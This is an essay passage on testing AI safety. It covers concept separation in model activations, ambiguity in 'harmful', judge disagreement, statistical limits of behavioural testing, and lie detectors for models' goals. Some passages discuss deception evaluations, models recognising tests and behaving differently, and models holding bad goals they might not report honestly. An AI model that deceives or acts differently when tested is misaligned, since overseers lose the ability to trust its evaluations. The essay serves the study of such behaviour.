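Whether people agree about a concept may affect how clearly a network separates it. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared three pairs of categories in GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large. They took 100 sentences per category and averaged each sentence's final-layer activation vectors. They then divided the typical distance between categories by the typical distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

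| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The spread of the vectors also differed clearly between the categories in the first two pairs. For hate speech, the difference in spread was marginal in GPT-OSS-20B and not significant in BERT. Adding an instruction to classify each text as hate speech or non-hate speech did not help.

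Ponde and colleagues connect the collapse to the contested boundary of hate speech, but topic may also contribute. The texts within each of the first two pairs differ in subject matter, whereas all the tweets concern the 2020 US presidential election. The team used a single source so that style and platform would not create a false difference. That is sensible for the hate pair, but it leaves no uncontested pair with equally similar texts. Past-tense and present-tense tweets from the same collection would be a useful control. If their ratio were also close to 1, contestedness would not be needed to explain the result.

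The ratio can also be near 1 when a border separates the categories almost perfectly. Suppose each category forms a round cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, and the two means are 4 apart. The average squared distance is 2,000 between two points in the same cloud and 2,016 between points in different clouds, a ratio of 1.008. The same reasoning applies to cosine distance, which is proportional to squared distance for vectors of equal length. Yet a flat border halfway between the means classifies 98% of points correctly. The result therefore shows that hate speech is not a major division in these vectors, but it is little evidence about whether a probe could find it. Ponde and colleagues also say that weak separation does not make classification impossible.

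### When there is no single intended extension

The second claim assumes that someone can state the intended extension. Because "harmful" is ambiguous and vague, it may have several defensible extensions, each with an unclear border. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* mainly warns that language models resolve this ambiguity and vagueness silently. For example, a school district in Iowa asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, which a yes-or-no answer hides.

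A test can hide a concept's border by leaving out ambiguous cases. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label responses as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, then removed the ambiguous ones. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but if deception has a sharp border, the removed responses are probably the most informative.

A panel of AI judges doesn't provide a correct answer either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an experiment by He et al. in which several models applied the written principles Anthropic uses in training. The judges disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. He et al. treat this disagreement as inconsistency that should be reduced by refining the rules. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* interprets it as a sign that several moral positions are reasonable, and argues that full agreement might be worse because it would suggest that only one reading is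 correct.

The three models record disagreement differently. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call a post harmful. A partition records only the majority's answer, so a network can score perfectly even though 40 people disagree with that answer. With overlapping sets, a developer can test each meaning of "harmful" separately, which handles the ambiguity but leaves the border of each meaning vague. With a graded concept, the developer can use 0.6 as the target, though disagreement between people doesn't make the concept itself graded. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do with the post. If the check reports that decision and the definition behind it, other people can at least see which extension the chatbot matched.

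### Testing behaviour alone

A developer might reply that none of this matters as long as the chatbot behaves well. The strongest version of this reply relies on random sampling. If people review 300 randomly chosen responses from real use and find no failures, the overall failure rate in that use is below about 1%, whatever shape the concept has. Cooney and colleagues describe a related "weak hope" for lie detectors. They argue that even a detector of general misbehaviour could be useful alongside other tools, because the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. They add that a model could have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly.

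But the reviewers still need to decide which responses were harmful. A bound of 1% is also weak when a single failure could be disastrous. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million responses without a failure. A tester who can't check that many has to look for failures where they are most likely, and that requires some view of the concept. The bound also applies only to the kind of use the sample came from.

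Testing a model before release avoids exposing users to its failures, but the model may recognise the tests and behave differently. The results can also be hard to extrapolate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed seven evaluations of strategic deception. Most used prompts that explicitly or strongly guided the model towards deceiving, and none adequately distinguished strategic reasoning from patterns learned from chat data, which could produce the same answers in the test but different ones elsewhere.

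Cooney and colleagues give the main argument for looking inside the network. A single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but evidence that the model also had a bad goal would be a stronger sign of further harm. Their "strong hope" is that lie detectors could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think current methods are far from achieving this.
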